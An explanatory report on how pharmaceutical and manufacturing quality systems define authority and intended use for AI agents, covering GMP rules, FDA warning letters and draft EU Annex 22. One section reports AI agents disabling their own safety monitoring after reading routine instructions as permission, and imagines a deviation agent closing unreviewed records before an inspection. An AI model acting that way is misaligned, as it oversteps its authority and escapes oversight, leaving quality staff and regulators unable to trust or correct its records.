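# Authority boundaries and intended use for AI agents in quality and manufacturing

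## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority in a quality system?

A quality system is the set of procedures, records and assigned roles a manufacturer uses to keep its products within specification and to deal with those that fall outside it. For medicines, the system is based on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules and official guidance on how companies must make and check drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the American rules. The rules for finished drugs date from 1978 and are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so quality staff cite a single rule as, for example, "21 CFR 211.22".

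An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out several steps, including actions in other systems. Manufacturers have begun to give agents work such as sorting defect reports, drafting procedures and opening corrective actions. An organisation gives an agent authority when it decides which steps the agent may take without asking anyone first. Quality systems already divide this kind of authority among people, for example when a plant handles a faulty batch.

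### A deviation in a tablet plant

Suppose an operator on a tablet press weighs a sample and finds the tablets heavier than the batch instructions allow. The operator stops the press, sets aside the drums filled since the last good sample and writes down what happened. The event is now a deviation, which is a recorded departure from an approved procedure, specification or expected result. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the government's online text of Part 211, lists weight variation among the in-process checks and requires staff to record and justify every departure from a written production procedure.

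The next steps follow WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a non-binding note for vaccine makers. Its scheme fits tablets equally well. Stopping the press and isolating the drums is a "correction", an immediate fix. Quality assurance staff should approve a correction beforehand if they can. Otherwise, authorised people on the shift may approve and carry it out, and quality assurance approves it as soon as possible afterwards.

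A quality assurance specialist then classifies the event by asking whether it could affect the product or the process, and whether it breaks an approved procedure or specification. Two noes make it an incident, which staff simply log. Otherwise, or in case of doubt, it is a deviation, and the specialist puts it in one of three classes:

- A minor deviation touches no quality attribute, critical process setting or critical piece of equipment. WHO gives the example of an inaccurate balance that staff use only for the gross weight of incoming raw materials.
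- A major deviation does touch one of these, but harm to patients is unlikely.
- A critical deviation makes harm to patients highly probable, as when a plant uses an expired or rejected active ingredient.

Overweight tablets may contain too much drug, so the specialist rates this deviation major. A minor deviation can also become major if it keeps recurring, so a sound classification depends on someone having searched the old records.

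A process engineer investigates. One common method, the "5 Whys", is to ask why about each answer until a root cause appears. The engineer learns that a technician changed a feeder setting during maintenance, and that no procedure required a weight check before restart. eCFR's *Production record review* (21 CFR 211.192) requires the company to investigate any unexplained discrepancy thoroughly, even if the batch has already shipped, and to extend the investigation to other batches that the same fault may have affected. So the engineer also examines every batch pressed since the maintenance.

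The findings go to the owner of the CAPA (corrective and preventive action), the formal process for removing the cause of a quality problem. The owner proposes a weight check after maintenance on this press as the corrective action, and the same check on the plant's other presses, which have not failed yet, as the preventive action. Quality assurance approves both before anyone carries them out, and the plant later verifies that they worked. The new check changes a written procedure, so it also goes through change control, the formal assessment and approval of a change before it takes effect. Production drafts the new wording and the quality unit approves it. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes much the same workflow from a research project on drug manufacturing, and stresses that the person who investigates a deviation may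 not approve the resulting CAPA.

The remaining decision is batch disposition, which means whether to release, reject or hold the batch. The tablets stay in quarantine while the quality unit reviews the production and control records. The plant must reject product that fails its specifications. It may reprocess the tablets, but only after the quality unit has reviewed and approved the plan. In the EU, a named individual called the Qualified Person must also certify each batch before release.

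"Quality unit" here means the group of people with legal responsibility and authority to approve or reject materials, products, procedures and specifications. Part 211 calls it the quality control unit. According to FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), companies generally divide its work between quality control, which evaluates materials and determines whether each batch is acceptable for release, and quality assurance, which reviews procedures and records and carries out audits.

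### How an agent differs from a drafting assistant

*Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade-press article, contrasts drafting assistants with agents. With a drafting assistant, the engineer chooses which evidence to paste in, here the press log and the maintenance record, and decides where the resulting report text goes next. An agent starts from a goal, such as investigating deviation 114. It opens the record, searches earlier deviations, selects the ones that look related, works out a possible cause, writes the report, enters a classification and sends the record to the next reviewer. The article adds that a company's inventory might list both systems as "AI supporting deviation investigations".

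In December 2025, FDA defined agentic AI as systems "designed to achieve specific goals by planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions", with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. The definition appeared in an announcement of optional tools for FDA employees and sets no rule for manufacturers. It also doesn't address whether the software can change an official record, which matters a great deal in a quality system.

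Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, build their scale around that question. They grade what a system can perceive and affect in five levels, and although their worked examples come from public administration, the levels translate easily to the tablet plant:

| Level | What the system can do | In the tablet plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and draft from supplied text | Summarise a press log that the engineer pastes in |
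| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Flag missing fields in a draft report |
| 3 | Read external sources but change nothing | Search ten years of deviations |
| 4 | Write things that are cheap to undo | Create a pending deviation record that a person can amend |
| 5 | Write things that are costly to undo | Close the deviation in the official system |

The drafting assistant sits at level 1. Safin and Balta also note that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself. A manager's approval does not make a level 5 write easier to undo.

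When software chooses its own steps, an early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose an air-pressure reading in a washing area is outside its limits for the fifth time in a year. WHO lists this kind of reading as an example of a minor deviation. An agent searches for earlier cases but misses all four because technicians described them in different words. It classes the event as minor, and minor deviations do not necessarily need a root-cause investigation, so nobody looks for the cause. The resulting record may still contain no false statements. *Why AI Agency Fundamentally Changes Risk*, by the consultancy PharmOut, describes the same compounding of errors and contrasts it with a static tool, which neither decides what happens next nor changes anything in the system. PharmOut sells training and advice on the subject, but the reasoning above does not rely on its claims.

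Factories have run automatic equipment for decades, and workflow software already routes deviations from person to person. Rombach and colleagues explain why agents are still a new case. Workflow software is designed for steps done either by a person, whose judgement the company trusts and checks later, or by a fixed script, whose output anyone can compare with a specification. An agent built on a large language model is neither. If it enters "major" in the severity field, the software can check that "major" is an allowed value but not whether it is correct.

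The line between agent and assistant is not perfectly sharp. Some systems that only advise people may count as agents under *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). For a quality manager, a list of the records the system can read, the fields it can change and the steps it can start is much more useful than the label.

### Capability, permission, authority and accountability

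A quality system has to distinguish four things that discussions of agents often conflate. Capability is what the agent can do. Permission is what its access to other systems lets it do. Authority is what the organisation has decided the agent may do, and the authority boundary is the limit of that authority. Accountability concerns who answers for the result.

All four can differ in a single case. Suppose the tablet plant installs a deviation agent. In trials, the agent has classified deviations, written investigation reports and completed closure forms, so its capability covers the whole job. The IT department copies a quality assurance specialist's access rights to the agent's account, which let it edit any deviation and close minor ones. The site's written procedure allows the agent only to search old records, propose a classification and draft a report. It also names the head of quality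 assurance as the agent's accountable owner.

An agent can have the capability and the account permission to close a minor deviation without having the plant's authority to do so. If it closes one anyway, the head of quality assurance has to answer for the closure inside the company, and the company has to answer for it to the regulator. Drapeau points out that when FDA objected in April 2026 to documents that AI agents had written for Purolea Cosmetics Lab, it sent the warning letter to the manufacturer.

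An agent can also have authority that it cannot use, as when the plant rewrites its procedure to let the agent open CAPAs but nobody updates the agent's account. It would be worse if managers let the agent determine root causes because it reliably finds old investigations. Drapeau warns that skill at retrieval does not establish skill at finding causes. The agent would then have authority for work that nobody had shown it could do.

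Writers use different terms for authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes technical capability, access permission and justified authority, which is close to the usage here. Drapeau and *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for deployed robots, both use "permission" for what the organisation has decided. Drapeau calls the actions an agent may take without further authorisation its "authority envelope", and divides work inside that envelope by decision right, from observing up to approving. In one of *ARC*'s examples, a robot that can work unsupervised in a warehouse keeps the same abilities when it moves to a care home, but its authorisation to work at that level of autonomy does not carry over.

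Zheng and colleagues turn the distinction into a procedure. Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which caps the freedom it could have. They then weigh the possible harm, the reversibility of its actions and the arrangements for accountability, and choose an allowed level at or below the cap. A very capable agent may therefore be tightly restricted, while a less capable one may be allowed to act freely within a narrow task. In their scheme, an agent should never operate above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. They base the model on ordinary work, where a person who is able to do a task may still need approval before starting it.

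AI agents are only partly comparable to employees. A specialist whose account can close any minor deviation will usually not close a colleague's. Shajari attributes this kind of restraint to professional judgement, supervision, and the risk of losing a job or reputation. Software can reproduce some of these controls, for instance by enforcing separation of duties through a compulsory second approval. But an agent has no career to protect, and nobody can assume that it will recognise an unusual case and hold back. The argument is conceptual, since Shajari tested only a simulated trading system. If it is right, it is hazardous to let an agent's account do more than the agent is authorised to do, even where the same gap would do little harm with a conscientious employee.

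### Work and authority in 21 CFR 211.22

Drug manufacturing rules separated doing work from having authority over it long before AI agents existed. The central text is 21 CFR 211.22, whose current wording appears in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. It gives the quality control unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" components, containers, in-process materials, packaging, labelling and finished drugs. The unit also has authority to review production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that the company fully investigated those that did. It must approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The company must put all these duties in writing.

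Pairing "responsibility" with "authority" matters because a quality unit with responsibility alone would answer for batches it had no power to stop. If a company hires another to make a drug, the hiring company's quality unit keeps this authority and must still approve or reject the product.

The operator at the press saw the overweight tablets first and may know better than anyone else that the batch is bad. The operator can stop the press and report the problem, but cannot reject the batch, because that decision belongs to the quality unit. Drapeau uses almost the same example. Being right about a batch does not give someone authority over it, so proof that an agent classifies deviations more accurately than people do would not, by itself, entitle the agent to decide them.

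The separation also limits the quality unit. In its 2006 guidance, FDA advises the unit not to take over the work of production staff, engineers or development scientists, and expects production and quality to stay independent of each other. FDA allows one person to do both jobs in very limited circumstances, but then recommends that another qualified person from outside production periodically review the quality work.

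Section 211.22 does not mention AI or prevent an agent from searching records or drafting a report. Part 211 has also long let machines do work that people would otherwise do. When one person weighs out an ingredient, a second person must normally examine each container. If automated equipment does the weighing, Part 211 requires only one person, who checks the result. The batch record must identify the person who checked each significant step performed by automated equipment.

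## What goes wrong when an agent's authority is unclear?

In the tablet plant, the deviation agent's account could close minor deviations, although the written procedure did not allow it to. Authority can fail in several other ways. Some have publicly documented cases involving AI, some have cases involving only people, and one is supported only by argument.

| Failure | How it might look in the tablet plant | Evidence so far |
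|---|---|---|
| Nobody exercises approval | A procedure that an agent drafted goes into use unread | FDA warning letter to a drugmaker |
| Scope spreads unnoticed | A classifier built for tablets starts rating deviations on the syrup line | A consultant's account of one drugmaker |
| An agent treats an instruction as permission | Told to clear a backlog, the agent closes records instead of sorting them | An AI company's report on its own agents, not from a factory |
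| The approver lacks power | A specialist rejects a batch report and a production manager ships the batch anyway | FDA letters about people |
| Access exceeds authority | An agent edits a master batch record because its account allows it | An FDA finding about people |
| Responsibility falls between companies | A contractor's agent drafts an investigation and each company assumes that the other checked it | FDA letters about people |
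| Skill at one task passes for authority over another | An agent that finds old cases reliably begins to name root causes | Argument only |

### Documents that nobody approved

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including two that it sold as relief for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent the company a warning letter on 2 April 2026. A warning letter is a public notice of significant violations. The company has 15 working days to answer, and FDA may seize products or seek an injunction if the violations continue.

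According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A master record is the approved template that staff copy for each batch, so an error in it can recur in every batch. FDA cited Purolea for failing to review the documents for accuracy and compliance under 21 CFR 211.22(c), which covers the quality unit's approval of procedures and specifications.

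The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which FDA requires under 21 CFR 211.100 to show that a process reliably makes product within its specifications. The owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

Purolea was therefore relying on the agent both to write documents and to tell the company which rules applied to it. FDA's account does not indicate that anyone had checked whether the agent could identify those rules. Because the agent had not mentioned validation, the owner assumed that nothing was missing. Hubmayr points out in *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences* that a professional-looking procedure can omit something fundamental without any visible sign.

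Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The company must also notify FDA before restarting, and FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. FDA also asked how Purolea would verify that its drugs on the market and still within their expiry dates met specifications. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, a news item from a European GMP training organisation, overlooks those drugs when it suggests that the deficiencies had no further consequences because production had ceased.

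Read literally, the restart condition is broader than 211.22(c). It would even cover a list of similar deviations that an agent retrieved for an investigator. But FDA wrote it for one company whose quality unit had failed at basic tasks, so it is weak evidence that FDA expects the same of every manufacturer.

It is also uncertain how agentic Purolea's software was. FDA uses the word "agents" but redacted the product details, and the only work it describes is drafting and, by the owner's account, giving advice. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), guessed that it was a commercial off-the-shelf tool. If so, it may have been at level 1 of Safin and Balta's scale, with no power to change an official record. The software did not have to exceed any permission for this failure to happen, because people at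 Purolea put its drafts into use without giving the approval that only they could give.

### How much of the Purolea case was about AI

Most of the violations had no evident connection with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading-bay door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test incoming ingredients, including some at risk of contamination with a substance that has caused fatal poisonings. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Better AI-written procedures would not have fixed these faults unless someone had followed them.

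Richardson reads FDA as accepting the use of AI for drafting but objecting that nobody who knew GMP reviewed the documents. FDA's text supports this. She also called the documents completely inaccurate, but FDA's published letter does not identify a particular error in them. Hubmayr blames automation bias, the tendency to check a system's output less carefully when it looks complete. That explanation fits Purolea less well, because FDA's complaint was that the company had failed to review the documents at all.

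Purolea would probably have received a warning letter even without AI. An owner who did not know about process validation could have copied another company's procedures and missed it the same way. But AI made it easy to produce a full set of quality documents without the knowledge needed to judge them, and the owner then cited the agent to explain why the company had missed a legal requirement. The case is good evidence that FDA will enforce the approval duty when AI writes the documents. We can infer little from it about how often agents cause such failures in companies whose quality systems otherwise work.

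### In what sense it was the first such letter

ECA's headline called the letter the first from FDA relating to AI. *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, an article on the trade news site NutraIngredients, counts it as the fourth to mention AI. Earlier letters exist, but the easily identified ones deal with something else.

In *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), a letter sent in February, FDA objected to the marketing of Exer Scan. The company had relied on an exemption for equipment that measures exercise, but it advertised AI that could screen for and diagnose muscle, bone and nerve disorders. FDA made a similar objection in August in *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025). According to the law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), the company went beyond the same exemption by promoting its app for "pre-diagnosing"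 conditions including Alzheimer's disease.

Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes between selling AI products, as Exer Labs and SeniorLife did, and using AI to run a company's own quality system, as Purolea did. It calls the Purolea letter the first FDA warning letter about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool. It was not the first letter relating to AI, since the letters to Exer Labs and SeniorLife came earlier.

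### A deviation classifier at the wrong site

A company can have a working approval step and still lose track of where its AI is used. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, described such a case in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), an article on proposed EU rules for AI in medicines manufacturing.

A European drugmaker built a tool to classify deviations. It used the incident description and the answers to a few questions it put to the person reporting the incident to propose a risk class and content for the corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The quality team had to approve each classification, and each one looked reasonable.

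Then a periodic review compared several months of results by site. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low, but the review found that some belonged in the high-risk class. The tool had learned from the records of a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and never rated an event above medium without them.

For example, a packaging line might put blister packs of 50 mg tablets in cartons for 5 mg tablets. A patient could take ten times the intended dose, yet the incident report might contain none of the words that signalled danger at the sterile plant. A low rating could also mean that the event gets no root-cause investigation, the step most likely to show that it was misclassified.

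Bhandari does not explain how the tool came to be used for packaging, but the company's remedy suggests that nobody had formally decided it was fit to classify packaging deviations. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at any site whose data it has not learned from. Before this requirement, the quality team was approving individual classifications. Those approvals could not replace that decision, because the pattern was visible only across many cases.

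The account has limits. Bhandari is a compliance consultant who does not name the client, say how many deviations the tool underrated, or report whether any affected product reached patients. The explanation is plausible, since models often do badly on cases unlike those in their training data, but outsiders cannot check it. This is still the most useful of the AI cases for a company with a competent quality team, because the staff were doing the review that Purolea had skipped.

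### An instruction that an agent treated as permission

An agent can also exceed its authority within the setting it was built for. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in its own software work in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Many instructions in quality work can be misread in the same way. Suppose the head of quality assurance at the tablet plant tells the deviation agent to clear the overdue records before Friday's inspection, meaning that it should complete the missing fields and send each record to a reviewer. The agent could also clear the records by closing them, which would take less time. The plant's procedure does not allow the agent to close records, but the agent's account does, and the recent instruction appears to call for it.

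A human specialist would probably ask what the manager meant, or would know that closing unreviewed deviations just before an inspection looks like concealment. The OpenAI incidents are evidence that an agent may instead treat the instruction as permission, but they do not show how often a different agent would do this under a pharmaceutical company's procedures.

### Quality units that could not stop a product

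FDA's restart condition for Purolea depends on a quality unit that can refuse to clear an agent's work. FDA has found companies where the unit lacks that power in practice. Its letters to K.C. Pharmaceuticals and Private Label Skin Care do not concern AI, but they show what happens when the person or group responsible for approval cannot enforce a refusal.

K.C. Pharmaceuticals makes sterile eye drops in California. Staff check that its filling line keeps microbes out by running a "media fill", in which they fill containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug and look for growth. Media fills failed in June, September and November 2024. According to FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), the company kept making and releasing sterile products, and in its investigations it named root causes without adequate support. In February 2026 it recalled all commercial products made between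 27 March and 7 November 2024.

In August 2026, FDA wrote that K.C.'s quality unit was "not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities" and told K.C. to give the unit sufficient authority and resources. K.C. had already promised to improve escalation, which means stopping and handing a case to a person with authority to decide it. FDA had also cited similar violations in a 2023 warning letter.

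A manufacturing contractor told Private Label Skin Care, which sells sunscreens and other skin products, about elevated impurities in one of its products. Private Label was responsible for rejecting the affected batches, but it kept distributing them and announced a recall only after FDA recommended in August 2025 that it consider removing them from the market. In *Private Label Skin Care, Inc* (2025), FDA cited the company for lacking an adequate quality unit with the authority to approve or reject products.

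Neither letter describes a manager overruling a quality specialist. FDA based its conclusion about K.C. on the company's inspection history, and the Private Label letter does not identify who decided to continue distribution. The letters are strong evidence that the companies did not stop product when they should have, but weaker evidence about what happened inside the companies.

Other quality units have had the power to reject a batch and not used it. *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports on a company that released a lot after insect larvae and heavy microbial contamination appeared in its aseptic processing area. The company suggested that insects had got into sealed monitoring plates, which FDA called an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". FDA concluded that the quality unit had failed in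 its responsibility to reject the lot. The remedy there is different from the one K.C. needs, because giving a unit more authority will not help if its staff do not use the authority they have.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA Form 483 Warning Letter Statistics*, a software vendor's compilation, lists failure to follow quality unit procedures as the most frequent finding in recent FDA drug inspections, with 184 citations in the 2024 financial year. The figure is second-hand, and a company can break a procedure for reasons unrelated to authority. Even so, a manufacturer that plans to rely on its quality unit to check an agent's work should first find out whether the unit can currently stop a batch. At a company like K.C., an agent's reports could carry a named approver and a signature even though nobody had the power to reject them.

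### Where the evidence runs out

Very few AI failures in regulated manufacturing have been documented. *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), by the regulatory data vendor Global Key Solutions, searched FDA warning letters and a database of inspection documents for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and reviewed five documents dating from before mid-April 2026. In each, the reference to AI was one of eight or nine observations and appeared beside more serious and better-established violations, such as inadequate microbial testing or the marketing of an unapproved device.

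That search would miss a letter that described the software in other words, and it could find only problems that had reached FDA's correspondence. But the Purolea letter still appears to be the only FDA warning letter about a drugmaker's use of AI in its own GMP work, eight months after FDA sent it. Most of the public detail comes from medicines because FDA publishes its warning letters. A car-parts supplier or chemical plant that catches an agent's mistake internally will often have no reason to publish it. The few known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such failures are.

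The closest precedent for an agent whose access exceeds its authority involves human users. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a company that did not adequately control its computer systems to ensure that only authorised staff could change master production and control records. An agent with an overly broad account could also make unauthorised changes, and could change many records before anyone noticed. This risk follows from how accounts work, but the finding does not show how often an agent would make such a change.

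The gap between companies also predates AI agents. A drugmaker and its contractor normally divide their GMP duties in a quality agreement. Hubmayr argues that an agreement is now incomplete unless it covers which uses of AI are allowed, what human oversight they need and what the drugmaker may audit. Suppose a contractor uses an agent to investigate the overweight tablets. The contractor may expect the drugmaker's quality unit to check the agent's report, while that unit assumes a human investigator wrote it. The drugmaker is still responsible for the product.

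Such a gap can be wide even without AI, as it was at Safrel Pharmaceuticals, a New Jersey company. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Safrel told FDA its quality unit did not oversee its suppliers and contract manufacturers. Safrel also did not obtain certificates of analysis, which list a batch's test results, for the drugs it received. One of its contractors had failed to comply with GMP in several FDA inspections. Hubmayr gives no example of a contractor's AI causing a similar failure, but a company with so little oversight would have struggled to find out whether a contractor was using an agent.

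The idea that people can mistake an agent's skill at one task for authority over another has the least evidence. Drapeau's example was an agent that retrieves old investigations well and then starts to determine root causes. Purolea comes close, since its owner relied on a document-writing tool for regulatory advice, but FDA does not report that she came to trust the tool because it had written good documents. A plant could test for this failure by separately scoring an agent's retrieval and its proposed root causes against investigations that experienced staff have already completed.

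## What must an intended-use statement say about an agent?

An intended-use statement records what task a system performs, on which inputs, in which process and under what conditions. A plant can score an agent's searches separately from its proposed root causes only after the statement lists them as separate tasks.

The intended-use statement has to come before testing, because a test result means little without it. Suppose the tablet plant tries its deviation agent on 200 old cases and the agent handles 190 correctly. The ten failures are the only packaging cases in the set. The agent has a perfect score on its task if the statement covers only the tablet presses, but it has failed every packaging case if the statement covers packaging too. Risk also depends on the intended use, since a missed record matters more if nobody else is searching. Staff also cannot tell that an agent has drifted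 outside its task unless the statement defines the task's limits.

"Intended use" here mostly means what a manufacturer uses software for in its own plant. In US device law, the term also concerns the purpose for which a company markets a product, and FDA's letter to Exer Labs was about intended use in that sense.

### Draft EU Annex 22

The most detailed definition for medicines factories is in *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's GMP guidelines. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, put the draft out for comment in July 2025.

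Section 3.1 calls for a detailed description of a model's intended use and the specific tasks it will assist or automate, based on in-depth knowledge of the process. The description should characterise the input data, including "all common and rare variations", a range the draft calls the input sample space. It should also identify limitations and inputs that may be wrong or biased. At the tablet plant, a common input would be a typed report with every field complete, and a rare one would be a scanned night-shift form that gives a press's nickname instead of its equipment number.

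A process expert is responsible for the adequacy of the description, and someone must approve it before acceptance testing begins. The draft does not specify who, though Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, takes the approver to be the process expert. The timing matters more than who approves, because approval before testing stops a team from redefining the task after seeing the results to fit whatever the model did well.

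Under section 3.2, the manufacturer divides the input sample space into subgroups where applicable, for example by site, equipment, material, defect severity or the decision itself, such as "accept" or "reject". The test data must include every subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. Ten packaging cases would be too few for most purposes, because an agent that is right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right about once in twenty attempts. Splitting results by site would also have revealed the problem with a deviation classifier that a drugmaker trained on a sterile site and then used at a packaging site.

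Later sections of the draft use this description repeatedly. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for the intended use, tests whether the model performs well on new data from that use, and regularly checks in operation that inputs still fall within it. If the manufacturer has tested the model less because a person makes the final decision, the statement must also describe that person's responsibility.

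### FDA's "context of use"

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, uses the term "context of use" for the "specific role and scope" of a model in answering a question. Defining it is the second of seven steps:

1. State the question of interest. In FDA's manufacturing example, a camera system inspects vials of an injectable drug, and the question is whether the vials meet their fill-volume specification.
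2. Define the context of use. The model analyses images of every vial, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, so the model does not determine release by itself.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
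7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

FDA rates the consequence of a wrong fill volume as high because it could lead to medication errors. It rates the model's influence as low because of the batch samples, which makes the overall risk medium. If the manufacturer stopped taking those samples, the decision would depend on the model alone and the risk would presumably rise to high, even though the software hadn't changed. The context of use therefore has to mention any other evidence people will rely on.

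If the evidence is inadequate at the seventh step, the company may add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, reject the context of use, or return to the second step to revise it. Where a person works with the model, FDA wants testing to cover how the two perform together.

The guidance covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including steps a manufacturer takes to comply with GMP. It excludes internal workflows that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It probably covers an agent that helps establish why tablets were overweight, but probably not one that reminds CAPA owners of due dates. A company whose inventory lists only "AI used in CAPA management" cannot tell whether the guidance applies.

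### Software assurance and the EU AI Act

A separate FDA guidance for medical device makers, on computer software assurance, covers software used in production or in the quality system. The manufacturer first identifies the software's intended use, then assesses what could happen if the software failed, chooses assurance activities to match and keeps a record of them. Software may be a direct part of production or the quality system, may only support them, or may do neither, as with ordinary email.

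A manufacturer can make this judgement separately for each function of a product, which suits agents well. An agent that searches complaint files and also puts stock on hold has at least two intended uses. An investigator may lose time or miss a pattern if the search fails, but unsafe devices may ship if the hold fails.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

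The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Annex 22's section on intended use has no matching term, although one would be useful to a plant running several agents.

### Who writes the statement

| Rules | Who is responsible for the statement | Status in December 2026 |
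|---|---|---|
| Draft EU Annex 22 | The medicines manufacturer, even if a supplier built the model | Draft |
| FDA's context of use | The drug company that relies on the model | Draft, and not binding even when final |
| FDA's computer software assurance | The device manufacturer that uses the software | Final since September 2025, not binding |
| EU AI Act | The provider, often the supplier | Law since August 2024; its definitions have applied since February 2025 |

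One agent can therefore have two conflicting intended-use statements. If a supplier advertises that its agent "finds root causes in minutes", that claim forms part of the intended purpose under the AI Act, but the tablet plant may still approve the agent only for searching old records. Under draft Annex 22, the plant may use the supplier's documentation but must have it available and review it, and a process expert is responsible for the description of the use.

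A manufacturer can also become a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance but not searching deviations. A plant that began using its deviation agent to rank operators by their errors could therefore become a provider without buying any new software.

The wording of Annex 22 may still change. As of 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online described it as a consultation draft that had drawn about 1,300 comments, with a final version expected by the end of the year. *Good manufacturing practice*, a European Medicines Agency page about a workshop in June and July 2026, shows that the agency was reconsidering the draft's exclusion of generative AI from critical work. The agency asked experts how manufacturers should validate models that adapt or give varying answers,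 so a final text that allows such models may need more than the present section 3.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the 2025 guidance as a draft. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* that the agency's drug centre also planned guidance on AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing for 2026. FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, so a search for the manufacturing guidance may need both terms.

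### Where the definitions strain

Annex 22's examples suggest a model that receives an item and returns a decision, such as a camera system that accepts or rejects a tablet. The manufacturer can collect tablets of every kind, run them through the model and count the errors. Similarly, FDA's vial system receives an image and returns an assessment of volume.

The deviation agent chooses most of its own inputs, and what it reads next depends on how it interpreted the previous document. If it can choose among six tools at each of five steps, there are 7,776 possible tool sequences, even without counting different search terms, so no plant can test them all.

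The final report may not show what the agent left out, as with the repeated air-pressure readings. Drapeau points out that even a competent reviewer can assess only the records the agent returned. If the intended-use statement lists only "draft investigation report" as the output, nobody has a reason to test how the agent selects records.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the draft annex never uses the word "agent". It classifies agents by their properties, so one built on a large language model counts as generative AI and may do only non-critical work. For that work, the draft makes qualified staff responsible for checking that outputs suit the intended use, and manufacturers may consider its other principles where applicable. A manufacturer would still need to describe the intended use, but the draft gives little guidance on how to do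 so for an agent.

FDA has acknowledged a similar problem in medical devices. In an August 2026 discussion paper quoted by Digital Health Insights, it warned that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit devices that use generative AI. FDA describes a possible alternative based on competency, loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. It would test a device on a set of abilities rather than on every case it might encounter.

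According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, one of those abilities is staying within scope. Testers would try to push the device outside its role, including through long conversations that drift. They would also mark it down for refusing legitimate requests. For agents, they would check whether the device recognises tool errors and stops for human review before irreversible actions. The tests would cover the finished device as the company intends to deploy it, not the underlying model alone.

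The paper's approach would work in a factory, although the paper concerns health care products, is not guidance and proposes no policy change. A plant that cannot list every sequence of steps an agent might take can still specify which records and tools the agent may use, what it must return and where it must stop, and then test whether it meets these requirements.

### Rewriting "AI used in CAPA management"

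Drapeau calls this entry nearly useless for governance because it could describe anything from finding old deviations to approving CAPA closure. The tablet plant can make the entry testable in a few steps.

An intended-use statement should start with a verb that names the agent's task. For example, "find and summarise closed deviations related to an open deviation" is better than "used in". Two people could still disagree about what "related" means, and so about whether the agent had failed. The plant could count a closed deviation as related if two experienced investigators, working separately, agree that it might bear on the cause or show that the problem has recurred.

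The statement must also specify the inputs, sites and products the agent covers. "Closed deviations" might include handwritten forms and records in another language from a plant the company bought last year. The process expert has to decide which of these are in scope, and each input in scope needs test cases. The syrup and packaging lines stay out of scope until someone has tested the agent on them.

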